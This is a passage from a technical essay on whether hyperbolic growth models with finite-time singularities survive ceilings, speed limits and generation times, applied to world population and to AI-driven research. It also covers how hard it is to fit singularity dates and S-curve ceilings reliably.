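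The other difficulty is that the derivation depends on the form of the term that slows growth near the ceiling. If growth is proportional to p·(K − p), a higher ceiling makes people multiply faster. In Verhulst's version, a higher ceiling lets growth continue for longer, but the percentage growth rate can never exceed r, so even an infinitely high ceiling gives only ordinary exponential growth. Verhulst's version seems more natural for a human population, since there is a limit to how fast people can have children however much food they have. It can produce a singularity only if something other than the ceiling makes growth accelerate.

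The x² term in the capped hyperbola already provides that acceleration, so K doesn't need to rise faster than x. If K is always twice x, growth is always half as fast as it would be without the ceiling, and the singularity moves from year 100 to year 200. If K is always ten times x, the singularity comes in year 111. But if K starts at 10 and rises only as the square root of x, growth ends when x and K both equal 100.

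### Growth in steps

New farmland, ports and power stations take time to build, so a ceiling may respond to the population of some years ago instead of the present one. Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2009), in *Punctuated Evolution due to Delayed Carrying Capacity*, put such a delay into Verhulst's equation. In their simplest units,

K = A + b·x(at an earlier time)

where A is the capacity that nature provides and b is how much each past member of the population adds. If the delay is long, x climbs to the ceiling set by the old population and waits there. When the ceiling catches up, x climbs again. The result looks like a staircase, with each step a small S-curve.

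With A = 1, b = 0.5 and a starting level of 1, the plateaus are at 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. With b = 2 instead, they are at 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on. The plateaus approach A/(1 − b) if b is below 1 and rise without limit if b is 1 or more. Yukalov and colleagues show that this unlimited growth can be exponential on average. It doesn't reach infinity in finite time, because the brake can only subtract from an otherwise fixed growth rate.

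The same holds even if the ceiling responds much more strongly. In *Population Dynamics with Nonlinear Delayed Carrying Capacity* (Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette, 2014), the ceiling K rises exponentially with the earlier population. When births exceed deaths and members of the population compete, x either levels off or keeps rising in steps without reaching infinity in finite time. The equations can produce a finite-time singularity if cooperation outweighs competition, since the squared term then adds to growth instead of reducing it. Sornette has therefore co-authored both a derivation in which a rising ceiling brings the singularity back, because more room speeds growth up, and models in which it does not, because more room only allows growth to continue.

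Growth that levels off at a series of ceilings could still follow a hyperbola overall if each ceiling were raised sooner than the last. Sandberg reviews a model of city growth in which resources eventually run short and the city collapses unless an innovation resets the limit, and each reset delays collapse for less time than the one before. In the worked example, a ceiling that rises tenfold at a time would have to go from 10 to 100 within about nine years of x reaching 10, and from 100 to 1,000 in under one year after that. How successive technologies replace one another is a question for the historical record.

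### Where ceilings come from

*Mathematics of Predicting Growth* (2015) argues that a fitted K should be called a "carrying capacity" only if someone can tie it to a known ecological limit, and that otherwise it is just a calculated limit. Fitted limits can vary widely with the data used. In Bradshaw (2026), a logistic-type model gives a maximum of 11.7 to 12.4 billion people when fitted to one phase of population growth, and 2.5 billion when fitted to another. One has to know what a ceiling consists of to judge how high it is and whether it can move.

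The most familiar ceilings come from limits on energy and materials. Taagepera treats dry land as the ultimate resource, and 10 billion people would have 1.5 hectares each. Better technology gets more out of the same land, and settling space would add more, but not exponentially forever. Sandberg points out that even at the speed of light, expansion reaches a volume that grows only as the cube of time. Growth that depends on materials must therefore slow to something like t³ in the very long run.

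Knowledge needs much less material. Sandberg cites a physical limit on information of about 10^43 bits for a system of one kilogram and one metre, which is so high that it rules out little besides infinite knowledge. A lower ceiling is possible if the universe contains a finite number of useful facts, each harder to find than the last. Knowledge would then follow a logistic curve, although the value people get from it might keep rising.

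Population can also reach a ceiling, but this usually limits an input to technological growth. In the two-equation model of people and ideas, a ceiling on population removes the singularity in technology, but technology can still grow. Critics who argue that technology will level off because population will level off need to show that nothing else, such as machines, can do the work of additional researchers, and that a constant number of researchers would run out of discoveries.

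Each device or method has its own physical limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* distinguishes several such limits for AI. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows for a given amount of energy, and the best possible neural network may get far less out of a chip than some other kind of program could. Chips, power and training data each set limits. A system may also stall earlier because its growing size and complexity become hard to manage. The paper criticises discussions that assume an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, when it might level off much lower. A ceiling on a device or method lasts only until somebody finds a replacement, so it is stronger evidence that growth will pause than that it will end.

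Some quantities have a ceiling by definition, so K doesn't need to be estimated. A percentage of a population, for example, cannot exceed 100%. Taagepera gives two examples from earlier work that fit power laws to such percentages. The formula for world literacy has a singularity in 2040 but passes 100% in 2034. The formula for the share of people living in cities of more than 250,000 has a singularity in 1990 but passes 100% in 1986. Each curve is certainly wrong by the date it reaches 100%, a few years before tc. The slowdown must come by that date but could come earlier, because the percentage could level off at, say, 60%.

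When there are several ceilings, the outcome depends on which one growth reaches first. Sandberg describes an early model by Taagepera that includes population, technology and non-renewable resources. If resources run short first, population levels off and then probably declines. If recycling becomes effective first, hyperbolic growth continues until it meets another limit. If population becomes very large while resources remain, growth changes from hyperbolic to doubly exponential. This removes the singularity date, but growth is still superexponential.

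### A ceiling that is far away

Defenders of these curves can accept all these ceilings and still ask how far away they are. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that if AI capability levels off many orders of magnitude above its starting point, a hyperbola might fit for only a short time but still be accurate over an enormous range of capability. It would probably stop fitting sooner than an exponential would, but not necessarily at a lower level of capability.

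The worked example supports this. The table gives the point at which the quantity is 10% below the uncapped hyperbola, with Verhulst's brake applied in every case.

| Ceiling (K) | Level at which x is 10% below the hyperbola | Year in which this happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 46 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 84 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 97 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10,700 | three days before year 100 |

With a ceiling of a million, the hyperbola stays within 10% of the true value while x rises by a factor of more than 10,000. Its failure in the last three days is a poor reason to reject it. An objector who thinks saturation matters sooner has to argue for a particular ceiling and explain why it would be low. The general claim that nothing can be infinite is not enough, because it is true of all four rows.

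But the defence needs a separate argument that the ceiling is far away, because a good fit so far doesn't show that. It also assumes that the brake acts late. With the fourth-root brake and the same ceiling of a million, the brake already cuts growth by almost a third when x reaches 10,000. A distant ceiling also allows growth rates that few real processes could reach. Percentage growth peaks at a·K/4, which is 25% a year if K is 100. If K is a million, the quantity doubles every two and a half hours at its peak rate. Neither a human population nor an industry that has to build factories could grow that fast, so for most quantities something else would limit growth before a ceiling that far away did.

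## Limits on how fast growth can repeat itself

On a power law towards a date, the percentage growth rate is m/(tc − t), which rises without limit as the date approaches. Anything with a top speed has to leave such a curve early, even if land, energy and materials are still plentiful. If the growth rate can't exceed g, the curve must fail by the time m/(tc − t) equals g, which happens at

t = tc − m/g

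A population that can grow by at most 4% a year must leave a hyperbola, where m = 1, at least 1/0.04 = 25 years before tc. If m = 2, it must leave the curve at least 50 years before tc. If mothers are 25 on average, sustaining 4% growth would require each woman to have five or six children who survive to have children themselves.

The table applies several limits on the growth rate to the worked example, in which the unlimited hyperbola reaches infinity in year 100. In each case, the quantity follows the hyperbola until its growth rate reaches the limit, and then keeps growing at that rate.

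| Highest possible growth rate | Year it leaves the hyperbola | Level in that year | Level in year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 2 | 5.4 |
| 4% | 75 | 4 | 10.9 |
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 27 |
| 100% | 99 | 100 | 272 |

If the growth rate has a maximum, hyperbolic growth becomes exponential once it reaches that maximum. The rate stops rising but doesn't have to fall, as it would if there were a ceiling on the level.

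*Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth*, a review of population models, describes a family of models in which people raise the Earth's carrying capacity at a percentage rate proportional to their number, while population can grow at a percentage rate of at most r. As long as capacity grows much more slowly than r, population keeps up with it and both grow hyperbolically. Once capacity grows much faster than r, population can't keep up and grows only exponentially, at rate r, even though spare room is becoming abundant.

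The formula tc − m/g gives the latest possible departure, and the real one can come much earlier. With a growth limit of 4% a year, population would have had to leave von Foerster's hyperbola by 2001. It would have had to leave Johansen and Sornette's curve, which has m = 1.35 and a date of 2052, by about 2018. But growth peaked at only about 2.1%, in 1962 according to *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth*. It then slowed because birth rates fell, long before people reached any biological limit on having more children.

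### Kapitza's repair of the population formula

The hyperbola N = C/(t1 − t) adds C/(t1 − t)² people a year, which becomes infinite at t1. Shortly before then, the population would have to double in less than a year, which is impossible because children take many years to grow up. Kapitza prevented this by adding a constant to the denominator:

dN/dt = C/((t1 − t)² + τ²)

Here τ is a time of the order of a human generation. As in Yakovenko's formula, τ matters only near t1. At t1 the yearly increase peaks at C/τ², and afterwards it falls as it rose. Integrating gives

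N = (C/τ)·arccot((t1 − t)/τ)

The arccot is the angle whose cotangent is the number in brackets. It rises from 0 in the distant past to π/2 at t1 and approaches π in the distant future. Population therefore levels off at πC/τ, twice its size at t1.

In 1996 Kapitza's preferred fit had C = 186 billion, t1 = 2007 and τ = 42 years. In this fit, annual growth peaks at 105 million people in 2007, when the population reaches 7 billion. Percentage growth peaks earlier, at 1.7% in 1989, and the population levels off at about 14 billion. In a later essay, Kapitza used a life span of 45 years, moved t1 to 2000 and expected the population to level off at 10 to 12 billion.

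The final population depends heavily on τ. Kapitza also tried values from 25 to 45 years, adjusting the other constants to match. All the curves put the population in 1990 between 5.1 and 5.3 billion, but they level off at between 13 and 25 billion.

Kapitza thought that the internal workings of the population set the limit, and rejected Malthus's view that a shortage of resources did. The length of a generation is a good reason for population to stop accelerating. But a speed limit alone would leave it growing exponentially, so the plateau needs another explanation. One can see this by using the solution to remove time from Kapitza's equation:

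dN/dt = (C/τ²)·sin²(τN/C)

When N is small, the right side is close to N²/C, which gives the hyperbola. When N reaches πC/τ, the sine is zero and growth stops. In this form the equation puts a ceiling of 14 billion on growth, which the length of a generation does not explain. *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth* calls Kapitza's repair the most insightful of its kind, but similarly objects that the equation is hard to justify and that the reasons for the peak and the plateau remain obscure.

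A good fit wouldn't settle what τ means either. Yakovenko rejects Kapitza's curve for population but finds that it fits the atmospheric carbon dioxide level since 1700, with τ = 40 years and t1 = 2030. Carbon dioxide has no generations, so one could get a τ of about 40 years without measuring anything about human reproduction. The similar value of τ might not be a coincidence, though, because the carbon dioxide level depends on what people burn.

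### Acceleration without a date

Capping the growth rate of population can remove the singularity in technology while still allowing technology to accelerate. In the two-equation model of people and ideas, technology S grows at a percentage rate proportional to population N. If N can grow no faster than a fixed rate g, its growth becomes exponential. The growth rate of S then also rises exponentially but remains finite at every date.

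*Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth* contains a version of this with economic output. Let S now be the surplus each person produces, as a multiple of what they need to survive. The surplus grows at a rate proportional to population, and population grows at a rate of r·S/(1 + S), which can never exceed r. Dividing one equation by the other gives N = N0·ln(1 + S), where N0 is a constant, so

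dS/dt ∝ S·ln(1 + S)

For large S, this is the equation dx/dt = x·log x, whose doubling times shrink too slowly to add up to a finite date. To solve it, let y = ln x. Then dy/dt = y, so y grows exponentially and

x = x0^(e^t)

If x starts at 2, it reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 million billion after four. A hyperbola with dx/dt = x² and the same starting value reaches infinity after half a unit.

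The surplus model fits the record until world population reaches about 2 billion. Its fitted value of r is 1.3% a year, but actual growth peaked at 2.1%. A limit on the growth rate estimated from a growth curve can therefore be much too low, and estimating it from how the growth happens is safer.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord suggests how AI research might follow the same equation. Let x be the number of AI systems doing research, and suppose each contributes in proportion to log x, because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. Ord concedes that this is a narrow target. Growth could easily fall below it if the researchers duplicate one another's work or use up the easy ideas, and growth proportional to x·(log x)² would have a singularity. The target becomes much wider once the model includes the time each improvement takes.

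### Growth in rounds

The differential equations so far assume that every gain starts contributing to further growth immediately, but real feedback takes time. Ord gives the example of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel that far, so the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart. That delay is too short to matter for most purposes, but an AI system may need months or years to produce a better successor.

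Ord calls the time one turn of the loop takes the generation time, a term also used for populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If it is constant, there can be no singularity however large the gains become. Take the rule that would give a hyperbola in continuous time, and add x² in each round. Starting from 1, the levels are

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, …

The number of digits roughly doubles each round, but each round adds only a finite amount, and only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. This holds even if the generation time varies, as long as it never falls below some positive minimum. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds before tc.

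Let T1, T2, T3 and so on be the lengths of the rounds, and let G1, G2, G3 and so on be the gains. Ord's theorem states that x has a singularity if and only if

- T1 + T2 + T3 + … has a finite sum, and
- G1 + G2 + G3 + … grows without limit.

Ord calls the requirement on the times the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps, and the requirement on the gains the boundlessness condition. The proof is short. If the times have no finite sum, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, so x is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, x never passes a certain level. If both conditions hold, all the rounds finish by a definite date and together carry x past every level.

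If rounds of growth shorten too slowly, there is no singularity, however large the gain from each round. For example, if the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about 100.6 years, and a singularity is possible even if the nth round gains only 1/n.

Working through Ord's two examples with numbers shows that whether a process has a singularity can reveal little about how fast it grows. In the example without a singularity, suppose each round multiplies x by 2^x, starting from x = 1. After four rounds, which take about two years, x has 620 digits. In the example with a singularity, x is only about 3 at that point. It reaches about 500 after a century and goes to infinity seven months later. Someone deciding whether to worry about fast growth should care more about the first process, although only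 the second has a singularity date.

The theorem also explains where a power law towards a date could come from in a process with rounds. Suppose each round multiplies the level by q and takes a fraction ρ (rho) of the time the previous round took. At the end of each round, the level lies on a power law with

m = ln q/ln(1/ρ)

If the level doubles each round and each round is half as long as the last, the exponent m is 1. If the level doubles but each round is only 10% shorter than the last, m is about 6.6, and the curve reaches infinity at ten times the length of the first round, measured from the start.

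Generation time, the time one round of growth takes, is different from doubling time, the time x takes to double. A loop that doubles x in one second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two seconds. When gains per round keep growing, doubling time can shrink towards zero while generation time stays constant, so a chart of ever-shorter doublings doesn't establish a singularity. A minimum generation time limits the percentage growth rate only if the gain per round is also limited. If each round takes at least T and multiplies x by at most q, the long-run growth rate can't exceed (ln q)/T, which is the g in the formula tc − m/g.

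### Solomonoff's example with a floor

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, described a loop in which the rounds do get shorter. Human computer scientists make computing cheaper at a steady exponential pace. If machines take over their work, then as computing gets cheaper, the same money buys more and faster machine researchers, which then take less time to make computing cheaper again.

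In the simplified version that Ord tells, one doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next half a year, and so on. The times add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings finish by month 48. Now suppose no doubling can take less than a month:

| Doubling takes | Finished in month | Level with a one-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 24 | 2 |
| 12 months | 36 | 4 |
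| 6 months | 42 | 8 |
| 3 months | 45 | 16 |
| 1.5 months | 46.5 | 32 |
| 1 month | 47.5 | 64 |
| 1 month | 48.5 | 128 |

At month 48, where the unlimited version diverges, the level is 64 times its starting value. One doubling a month is a growth rate of ln 2, or 0.69 a month, so with m = 1 the curve must fail by month 48 − 1/0.69, or about month 46.6. This general bound agrees with the table, since the floor starts to matter at month 46.5.

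The level keeps doubling every month after that, so by month 60 it is 262,144 times the start. Changing the floor has a modest effect on the level at month 48 and an enormous effect a year later:

| Shortest possible doubling | Level at month 48 | Level at month 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 | 16 |
| 6 months | 16 | 64 |
| 1 month | 64 | 262,144 |
| a quarter of a month | 256 | about 7 × 10^16 |

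In the top row, growth settles at a pace that people could probably follow. In the bottom row, the floor makes almost no practical difference.

Solomonoff's own equations are less tidy. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting machines, with today's human community as 1. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys and R the rate of spending on AI researchers. Then

dc/dt = R·x

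d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Solomonoff set A = (ln 2)/4, so that the cost of computing halves every four years when c = 1. Eliminating x gives

dc/dt = A·(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² term produces a singularity for any positive R. Solomonoff puts this "infinity point" 4.62 years away if R = 1, 11.11 years if R = 0.1 and 21.51 years if R = 0.01. Cutting spending (R) by a factor of 100 therefore makes the time to the singularity less than five times as long.

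Solomonoff didn't believe growth would actually become infinite, and warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. The weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. It had done so only because transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced transistors, and nobody could be sure that further replacements would follow. Solomonoff still thought the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years before the infinity point with R = 0.1.

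That reading of the curve assumes extraordinary speed, even though it sounds cautious. In the model, the cost of computing halves every 4/c years, so when c reaches 100, it halves every two weeks. Manufacturers can't design a chip, build it and put it to work that quickly with current methods.

Suppose instead that the cost can never halve in less than a year. This floor takes effect when c reaches 4, about eight years in. With the floor, c no longer becomes infinite. It is only about 17 at the old infinity point, so the original curve is badly wrong about the level at that date. But c still reaches 100, Solomonoff's milestone, only about three years late, in about year 14 instead of year 11.

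### How firm the floors are

Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that could improve AI differ greatly in length. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, a better way of training models takes months, and a better scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps) can take seconds. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold will probably find some improvements and then run out of them, because the model inside stays the same.

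This is a persuasive argument that some floor exists, but it doesn't say where the floor is. The answer depends on which parts of a round faster machines can shorten. Suppose that in the opening 24-month doubling, 23 months are research that speeds up as computers do, and one month is manufacturing that never speeds up. After n doublings, the elapsed time in months is

46·(1 − 1/2^n) + n

Research never takes more than 46 months in total, however many doublings occur, but manufacturing adds one month to each doubling. At month 48 the level is 16, compared with 64 when a one-month floor applies to the whole round. By month 60 it is 16,384. The fixed month is 4% of the first round but nearly 60% of the sixth. An activity too minor to notice at the start can therefore determine the eventual growth rate, which makes it hard to identify the floor from early data.

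Some minimum times are much harder to shorten than others. Pregnancy takes nine months and children need more than a decade to mature, and wealth and knowledge have barely changed either. The time needed to build a chip factory depends partly on physics and partly on how many people, machines and permits are available, so better technology could shorten it. Growth can also get around a minimum time by moving to another feedback loop. If new chips take years, developers can look for more efficient programs to run on the chips they have. Those gains may run out sooner, but while they last, growth doesn't have to wait for new chip factories.

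The critic's case is strongest when every route to further growth includes the same slow step. Human population growth nearly meets this condition, since there is only one way to make more people. It is harder to show that technological growth does. Ord suggests requiring leading AI developers to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. This would replace some of the guesswork about minimum generation times with measurements.

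If generation time reaches a floor, and each round still multiplies capability by a constant factor, Ord expects AI progress to be exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As machines take over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth becomes superexponential. When rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, and later levels off towards a ceiling. A power law that diverges at a finite date could fit the superexponential phase well and fail as soon as that phase ended. If each round instead adds a constant amount of capability, growth is only linear once generation time reaches its floor.

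Growth could still be fast in human terms despite these limits. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration and no singularity, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

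## What a fit can and cannot reveal

Ceilings and speed limits bend a growth curve before its singularity date. Quite different curves can fit the same record almost equally well, so it is hard for a forecaster to predict the bend from the data, or even to get a reliable singularity date from the part of the record that the limits haven't affected yet.

The power law x = B/(tc − t)^m has a scale B, an exponent m and a date tc, which are all free parameters and are usually chosen by least squares. A computer searches for the values that minimise the root-mean-square (r.m.s.) error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the curve and the data points. A formula gives the best B for any tc and m, so the difficulty is in finding tc and m together.

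Johansen and Sornette found that this search is "highly degenerate" for their data, meaning that many combinations of date and exponent have errors within a few percent of one another. They therefore also fitted the data with tc fixed in advance. If the chosen tc is right, a plot of ln x against ln(tc − t) is a straight line with slope −m. They say this method gives "reliable and unique results", but each choice of date gives its own best exponent. When they moved tc from 2040 to 2060, the exponent rose from 0.68 to 0.86 for the Dow Jones share index and from 1.10 to 1.40 for the S&P index. They considered the power law compatible with the data throughout. For world population, a later date improved the fit to recent centuries and worsened the fit to early ones, so the straightness of the line did not strongly favour any date.

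### Why the date and the exponent trade off

Since the growth rate is m/(tc − t), the time left before the singularity is m divided by the growth rate. A quantity growing at 2% a year reaches infinity in 50 years if m = 1 and in 100 years if m = 2. Today's level and growth rate can be the same in both cases, so telling them apart also requires measuring how fast the growth rate is rising. The difference is small. After ten years, growth would be 2.5% a year if m = 1 and 2.2% if m = 2.

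The table shows how much data it takes to tell a curve with m = 1 from one with m = 2. The true curve is the worked example, x = 100/(100 − t), which has m = 1 and a singularity in year 100. Each row compares it with the m = 2 curve that stays closest to it over the whole record.

| Record ends in year | Level by then | Singularity date of the rival | Largest gap between the curves |
|---|---|---|---|
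| 50 | 2 | year 171 | 1.5% |
| 75 | 4 | year 150 | 6% |
| 90 | 10 | year 132 | 16% |

If the record covers one doubling and the data are accurate to 2%, nobody can tell a singularity in year 100 from one in year 171. A longer record helps if its early part is accurate. World population doubled more than four times between the year 1 and 1999, which ought to be enough, but Johansen and Sornette point out that the figures for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical regression, so some of the early curve's smoothness may come from the estimation methods.

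Johansen and Sornette also argue that as tc approaches, the acceleration dwarfs any bounded noise, so the data should follow the power law more and more closely. This is true of the equation, but a real quantity is most likely to have departed from the power law in the years just before tc, the same years whose data would best determine the date.

Noise can move the singularity itself as well as distort measurements of it. In their 2014 paper on delayed ceilings, Yukalov and colleagues found that even a little noise in the growth process "profoundly affects" when their equation reaches infinity. They also showed that one can predict the date from early growth, but for solutions of their own equation that have a singularity, whereas someone studying real data doesn't know that there is one.

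### Johansen and Sornette's dates for world population

Johansen and Sornette fitted the simple power law plus a constant, leaving tc free, and got a singularity in 2078, with m = 1.9 and an r.m.s. error of about 110 million people. They then added oscillations that become more frequent as t approaches tc, using a cosine of ln(tc − t). The best fit with this formula put the singularity in 2056, with m = 1.4 and an error of about 30 million. A second solution of the same formula gave 2079.

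The oscillating formula has seven parameters, and the main dataset has only 18 points. Johansen and Sornette reply that three of the seven are key variables: the date, the exponent and the frequency. They calculate three others directly from these, and treat the last as a choice of time unit. This makes the best fit easier to find, but parameters calculated from the data still help the curve match it. Even after a standard correction for the three extra parameters, the oscillating curve's error is less than a third of the simple curve's. It describes the record much better, but a better fit doesn't show that its date is correct.

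To test the date, they repeated the fit after dropping up to three points from either end of the record, and once after adding the United Nations estimate that population would reach six billion in October 1999.

| Period covered | Points | tc | m | Years from the end of the data to tc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1998 | 18 | 2056 | 1.39 | 58 |
| 1000–1998 | 17 | 2053 | 1.35 | 55 |
| 1250–1998 | 16 | 2059 | 1.45 | 61 |
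| 1500–1998 | 15 | 2058 | 1.43 | 60 |
| 0–October 1999 | 19 | 2062 | 1.46 | 62 |
| 0–1990 | 17 | 2043 | 1.24 | 53 |
| 0–1980 | 16 | 2043 | 1.25 | 63 |
| 0–1970 | 15 | 2034 | 1.20 | 64 |

Johansen and Sornette set aside the fit to data ending in 1970, which they considered significantly different from the rest. The other seven fits give dates from 2043 to 2062, hence their estimate of 2052 ± 10.

The interval measures how far the date moves when someone adds or removes a few points. It is not a margin of error in the usual sense, because Johansen and Sornette attach no probability to it and the eight fits are far from independent, with twelve points appearing in all eight datasets. The interval also doesn't account for errors in the population estimates or the chance that the formula is wrong. It excludes both the 2078 from their simple curve and the 2079 from their oscillating one.

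The fit they set aside is arguably the most informative. It uses only data from before the slowdown, and it gives the earliest date for the singularity. As the end of the record moves from 1970 to 1999, that date moves from 2034 to 2062, staying 53 to 64 years after the last data point. Adding the single point for October 1999 delays it by six years. If the date were a real property of the growth process, new data should have made the estimate more precise without pushing it back by almost a year for each year added to the record.

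The table also shows the trade-off between date and exponent, with later dates generally paired with larger exponents. Without the oscillations, all five fits that run to 1998 or beyond imply growth of about 1.6% a year in 1970, although their dates differ by up to nine years. The data determine the ratio of m to the time remaining much better than they determine either quantity separately.

More data don't necessarily solve this problem. Johansen and Sornette fitted a more elaborate oscillating curve to about 2,500 monthly values of the Dow Jones index. Their three best fits have singularities in 2053, 2046 and 2067, and their errors differ by less than 0.3%. Johansen and Sornette agree that the error alone can't identify the right fit, so they accepted only fits whose exponent and frequency resembled those from earlier market crashes, which ruled out most candidates. They found the agreement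 between 2053 for shares and 2056 for population remarkable, but it is less convincing because the fits with singularities in 2046 and 2067 matched the share index almost equally well.

### Can the data show a ceiling early?

With Verhulst's brake, a quantity at a tenth of its ceiling K grows 10% more slowly than the pure power law implies, for example at 1.8% a year instead of 2%. Measuring growth requires comparing two levels, each with its own error. If each count could be 3% too high or too low, two counts taken ten years apart could put a true rate of 2% anywhere between about 1.4% and 2.6%, so they could not reliably distinguish it from 1.8%.

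Fitting a curve to the whole record makes the ceiling even harder to detect, because the other parameters adjust to compensate for it. The capped hyperbola with K = 100, for example, reaches a level of 10 in year 92. An ordinary hyperbola drawn through its first and last points stays within 2.3% of it for all 92 years. The ceiling's only visible effect on the fit is to move the singularity from year 100 to year 102.7. The capped curve's percentage growth rate peaks in year 102.6, so a forecaster with 92 years of quite good data would see no sign of a slowdown only a decade away.

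A brake that acts later, such as the squared one, is even harder to detect. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) argues that, for sigmoids (S-shaped curves) in general, early data contain plenty of information about the initial growth rate but very little about the final level, because the term that slows growth has barely begun to act. Small amounts of noise therefore make estimates of the final level very uncertain. For some plausible families of curves, even perfect early data might reveal nothing about it.

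Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker measured how large these errors are for the logistic curve. They generated data from curves with known ceilings, added random noise, and fitted logistic curves to the results about 35,000 times. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) gives a rule of thumb from this work: if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence.

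That is respectable accuracy, but it comes late. Halfway up a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate has already halved, so the slowdown is clear without a fit. The rule also assumes that the true curve is logistic. In practice the forecaster has to guess the shape too, which can only add to the error.

Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007), who estimates having fitted 15,000 to 20,000 logistic curves to real data, warns that fitted curves flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows. To compensate, Modis fits each series several times with different weights on the data points and, within reason, keeps the highest ceiling. Even with this precaution, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Modis replied to critics that this error was within the expected range, which is fair,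 but a range that wide is also a reason not to rely on the ceiling.

*A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) confirms the bias with simulations. Fitted ceilings were too low on average, even when the data covered 30% of the curve, and they varied widely between simulations. The bias appeared with both symmetric and asymmetric S-curves and with several kinds of noise. Growth rate estimates were roughly unbiased. Wagenvoort partly corrects the ceiling estimates by generating artificial data from the fitted curve, refitting them, and measuring how far the ceiling falls. This correction works only if the forecaster knows what kind of curve and noise produced the original data.

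The ceiling a fit implies depends mostly on the choice of formula. A critic who fits an S-curve to early growth will probably find a ceiling that is too low, while an enthusiast who fits a power law that goes to infinity at a finite date will find no ceiling.

### No finite record can show a singularity

There is a deeper problem than noise. Suppose x grows at a speed f(x) that depends only on its level. The time it takes to climb a small step dx is dx/f(x), so the time needed to climb from the starting level x0 to infinity is

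∫ dx/f(x), from x0 to ∞

The curve has a singularity if this integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The integral runs over every level up to infinity, but a record covers only the levels that x has already reached, so even perfect data couldn't settle whether the condition holds. If f(x) is x² up to today's level and proportional to x beyond it, the record so far is a perfect hyperbola and the future is an ordinary exponential. A quantity that has grown exponentially until now could also start to grow faster than exponentially and reach infinity in finite time.

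An accelerating record is still evidence. Ord recommends measuring the elasticity of growth, the percentage by which the speed f(x) rises when x rises by 1%. In the equation dx/dt = a·x^(1+δ), the elasticity is 1 + δ. A value above 1 favours a singularity and a value below 1 counts against it. Ord regards this evidence as limited and would also look at how the elasticity is changing and how far the generation time can fall.

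Rising growth rates alone are weaker evidence. Ord's example is a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. If the pattern continued, the quantity would grow roughly like e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date, although many people would see a hyperbola in those figures. This also weakens the defence that nobody expects a real infinity, since the date at which a fitted hyperbola becomes infinite loses its special status if a curve that never becomes infinite can match the same record.

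### Better ways to compare curves

Fitting can still show that growth has accelerated and rule out curves that fit badly, but a fair comparison requires the same error measure for every curve. Johansen and Sornette fitted the level of population in one method and its logarithm in the other, so the errors from the two methods can't be compared. An error of 5% in a population of six billion is 300 million people, about as many as were alive in the year 1. The early centuries therefore have little effect on a fit to levels, while a fit to logarithms gives a 5% error the same weight in every century.

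The result also depends on which curves are compared. Johansen and Sornette show convincingly that a power law beats an exponential, but an exponential is easy to beat when the data accelerate. Growth like e^(0.05t²), or a hyperbola with a ceiling, would be a harder test. A sensible comparison also penalises extra parameters and reports any fitted date at the edge of the range searched. Such a date, as in the half-joking essay about AI measures, suggests that a curve with no finite date would fit better.

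A more demanding test is to fit the curve to the earlier part of the record and compare its forecast with what happened later. Johansen and Sornette's fit to data ending in 1970 allows a rough test of this kind. Their curve is more complicated than an exponential and described the past better, but it predicted the next 25 years worse. Without its oscillations, the curve takes population from 4 billion in 1974 to about 7.6 billion in 1999, when the actual figure was 6 billion. The oscillations are only 5 to 10% as large as the power law, so they could explain part of the gap but not all of it. An exponential that continues the 1970 growth rate of 2.1% a year gives about 6.7 billion, which is also too high but a good deal closer.

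Wagenvoort ran tests like this on 120 historical records of growth, most of them for technologies. An asymmetric S-curve predicted hidden data better than the usual symmetric one. The forecast ranges were wide but well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fell inside them about as often as they should. For solar power in 2050, the central forecast is roughly 80 petawatt-hours a year and the 90% range runs from 13 to 470, a factor of 36. Since the range is this wide even for a technology with decades of good data, ten years either side of 2052 looks far too confident.

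A third check is to plot the growth rate against the level. This doesn't require choosing tc first, and the main kinds of growth have easily distinguishable shapes on the plot.

| Kind of growth | Growth rate plotted against level |
|---|---|
| Exponential | flat |
| Logistic | falls in a straight line to zero at K |
| Power law towards a date | keeps rising |
| Hyperbola with Verhulst's brake | rises until half of K, then falls to zero at K |
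| Hyperbola with a limit on the growth rate | rises, then stays flat |

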